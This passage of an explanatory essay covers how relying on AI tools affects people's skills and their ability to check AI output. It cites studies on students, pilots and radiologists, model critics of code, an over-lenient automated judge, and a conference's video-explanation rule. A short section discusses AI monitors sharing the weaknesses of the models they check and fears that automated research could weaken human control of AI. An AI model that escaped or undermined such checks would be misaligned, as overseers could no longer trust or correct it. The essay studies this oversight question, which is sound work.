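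How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who handed over the whole task or relied on it to fix each error tended to score below 40%, while those who asked about concepts, or had it explain the code it had written, scored 65% or more. Each group had only a few people, and the more curious programmers may have asked better questions but scored well however they used the assistant.

A larger trial shows that a tool's design can affect how well people later do without it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school pupils mathematics practice with an ordinary GPT-4 chat window, a version that gave hints instead of answers, or no AI. Pupils with the ordinary version did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam where nobody had it. Pupils with the hint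 version did even better in practice, and did not do significantly worse in the exam than those who had practised without AI.

Both trials measured new material over a short period, so neither shows what happens to experts' existing skills. Airline pilots are a better comparison because they have worked with automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots were rusty but could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising when an instrument had failed. If other professions follow this pattern, experts will keep their routine technique longer than their ability to notice that something is wrong.

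### Does checking need unaided practice?

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the classic argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process because the machine does it better than people, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which people build and keep by doing the work the machine now does. A more reliable machine gives the person less practice, so its rare failures are likely to be harder to handle.

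The argument applies to checking AI's work only if people with more skill are better at catching errors. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) found evidence for this in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They showed 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of scans correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly, and even the most experienced rated only 46% correctly.

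In AI research, the worry extends to safety. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a July 2025 workshop where experts discussed whether automated research could leave people less able to understand and control AI. Other observers saw AI as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

Most professions have no automatic checker like Lean, which verifies formal proofs. A program can confirm that the figures in a contract add up, but not that the contract protects the client.

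Other models can check work that no formal system can verify. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model, far weaker than current ones, to criticise code. It caught more errors than human contractors paid to review the same code. Contractors working with the model caught about as many errors as the model alone and reported fewer that did not exist.

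However, a model that checks another model's work can share its weaknesses. People discovered that the automated judge on the Remote Labor Index was too lenient by comparing its verdicts with those of skilled evaluators. Some people therefore need to keep enough skill to test the checkers, but not everyone who uses AI does. An employer could have a small group regularly work without AI and compare their results with the AI's, while everyone else uses whatever works best.

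### Explaining a paper on video

The computer science conference STOC has begun to require evidence that authors understand their own work. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission to the 2027 conference needs a video in which an author explains the work. Each author may submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

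The conference lets authors submit a proof that came entirely from a model once they have learned to explain it, so its rules require them to understand the result but not to practise proving theorems unaided. This suits a field where a program can certify the proof and the main shortage is of people who understand it. It would suit medicine less well, because a doctor who can explain an AI's diagnosis may still be unable to tell when it is wrong.

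A video is also fairly weak evidence of understanding, since an author can rehearse a script written by a model. The rules have not prevented a large increase in submissions either. The public list showed 1,665 in November, compared with about 800 at each of the two previous conferences. *How Will We Judge?* (2026), by Lance Fortnow, describes a stricter test for hiring proposed by a group of theory faculty. Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them.
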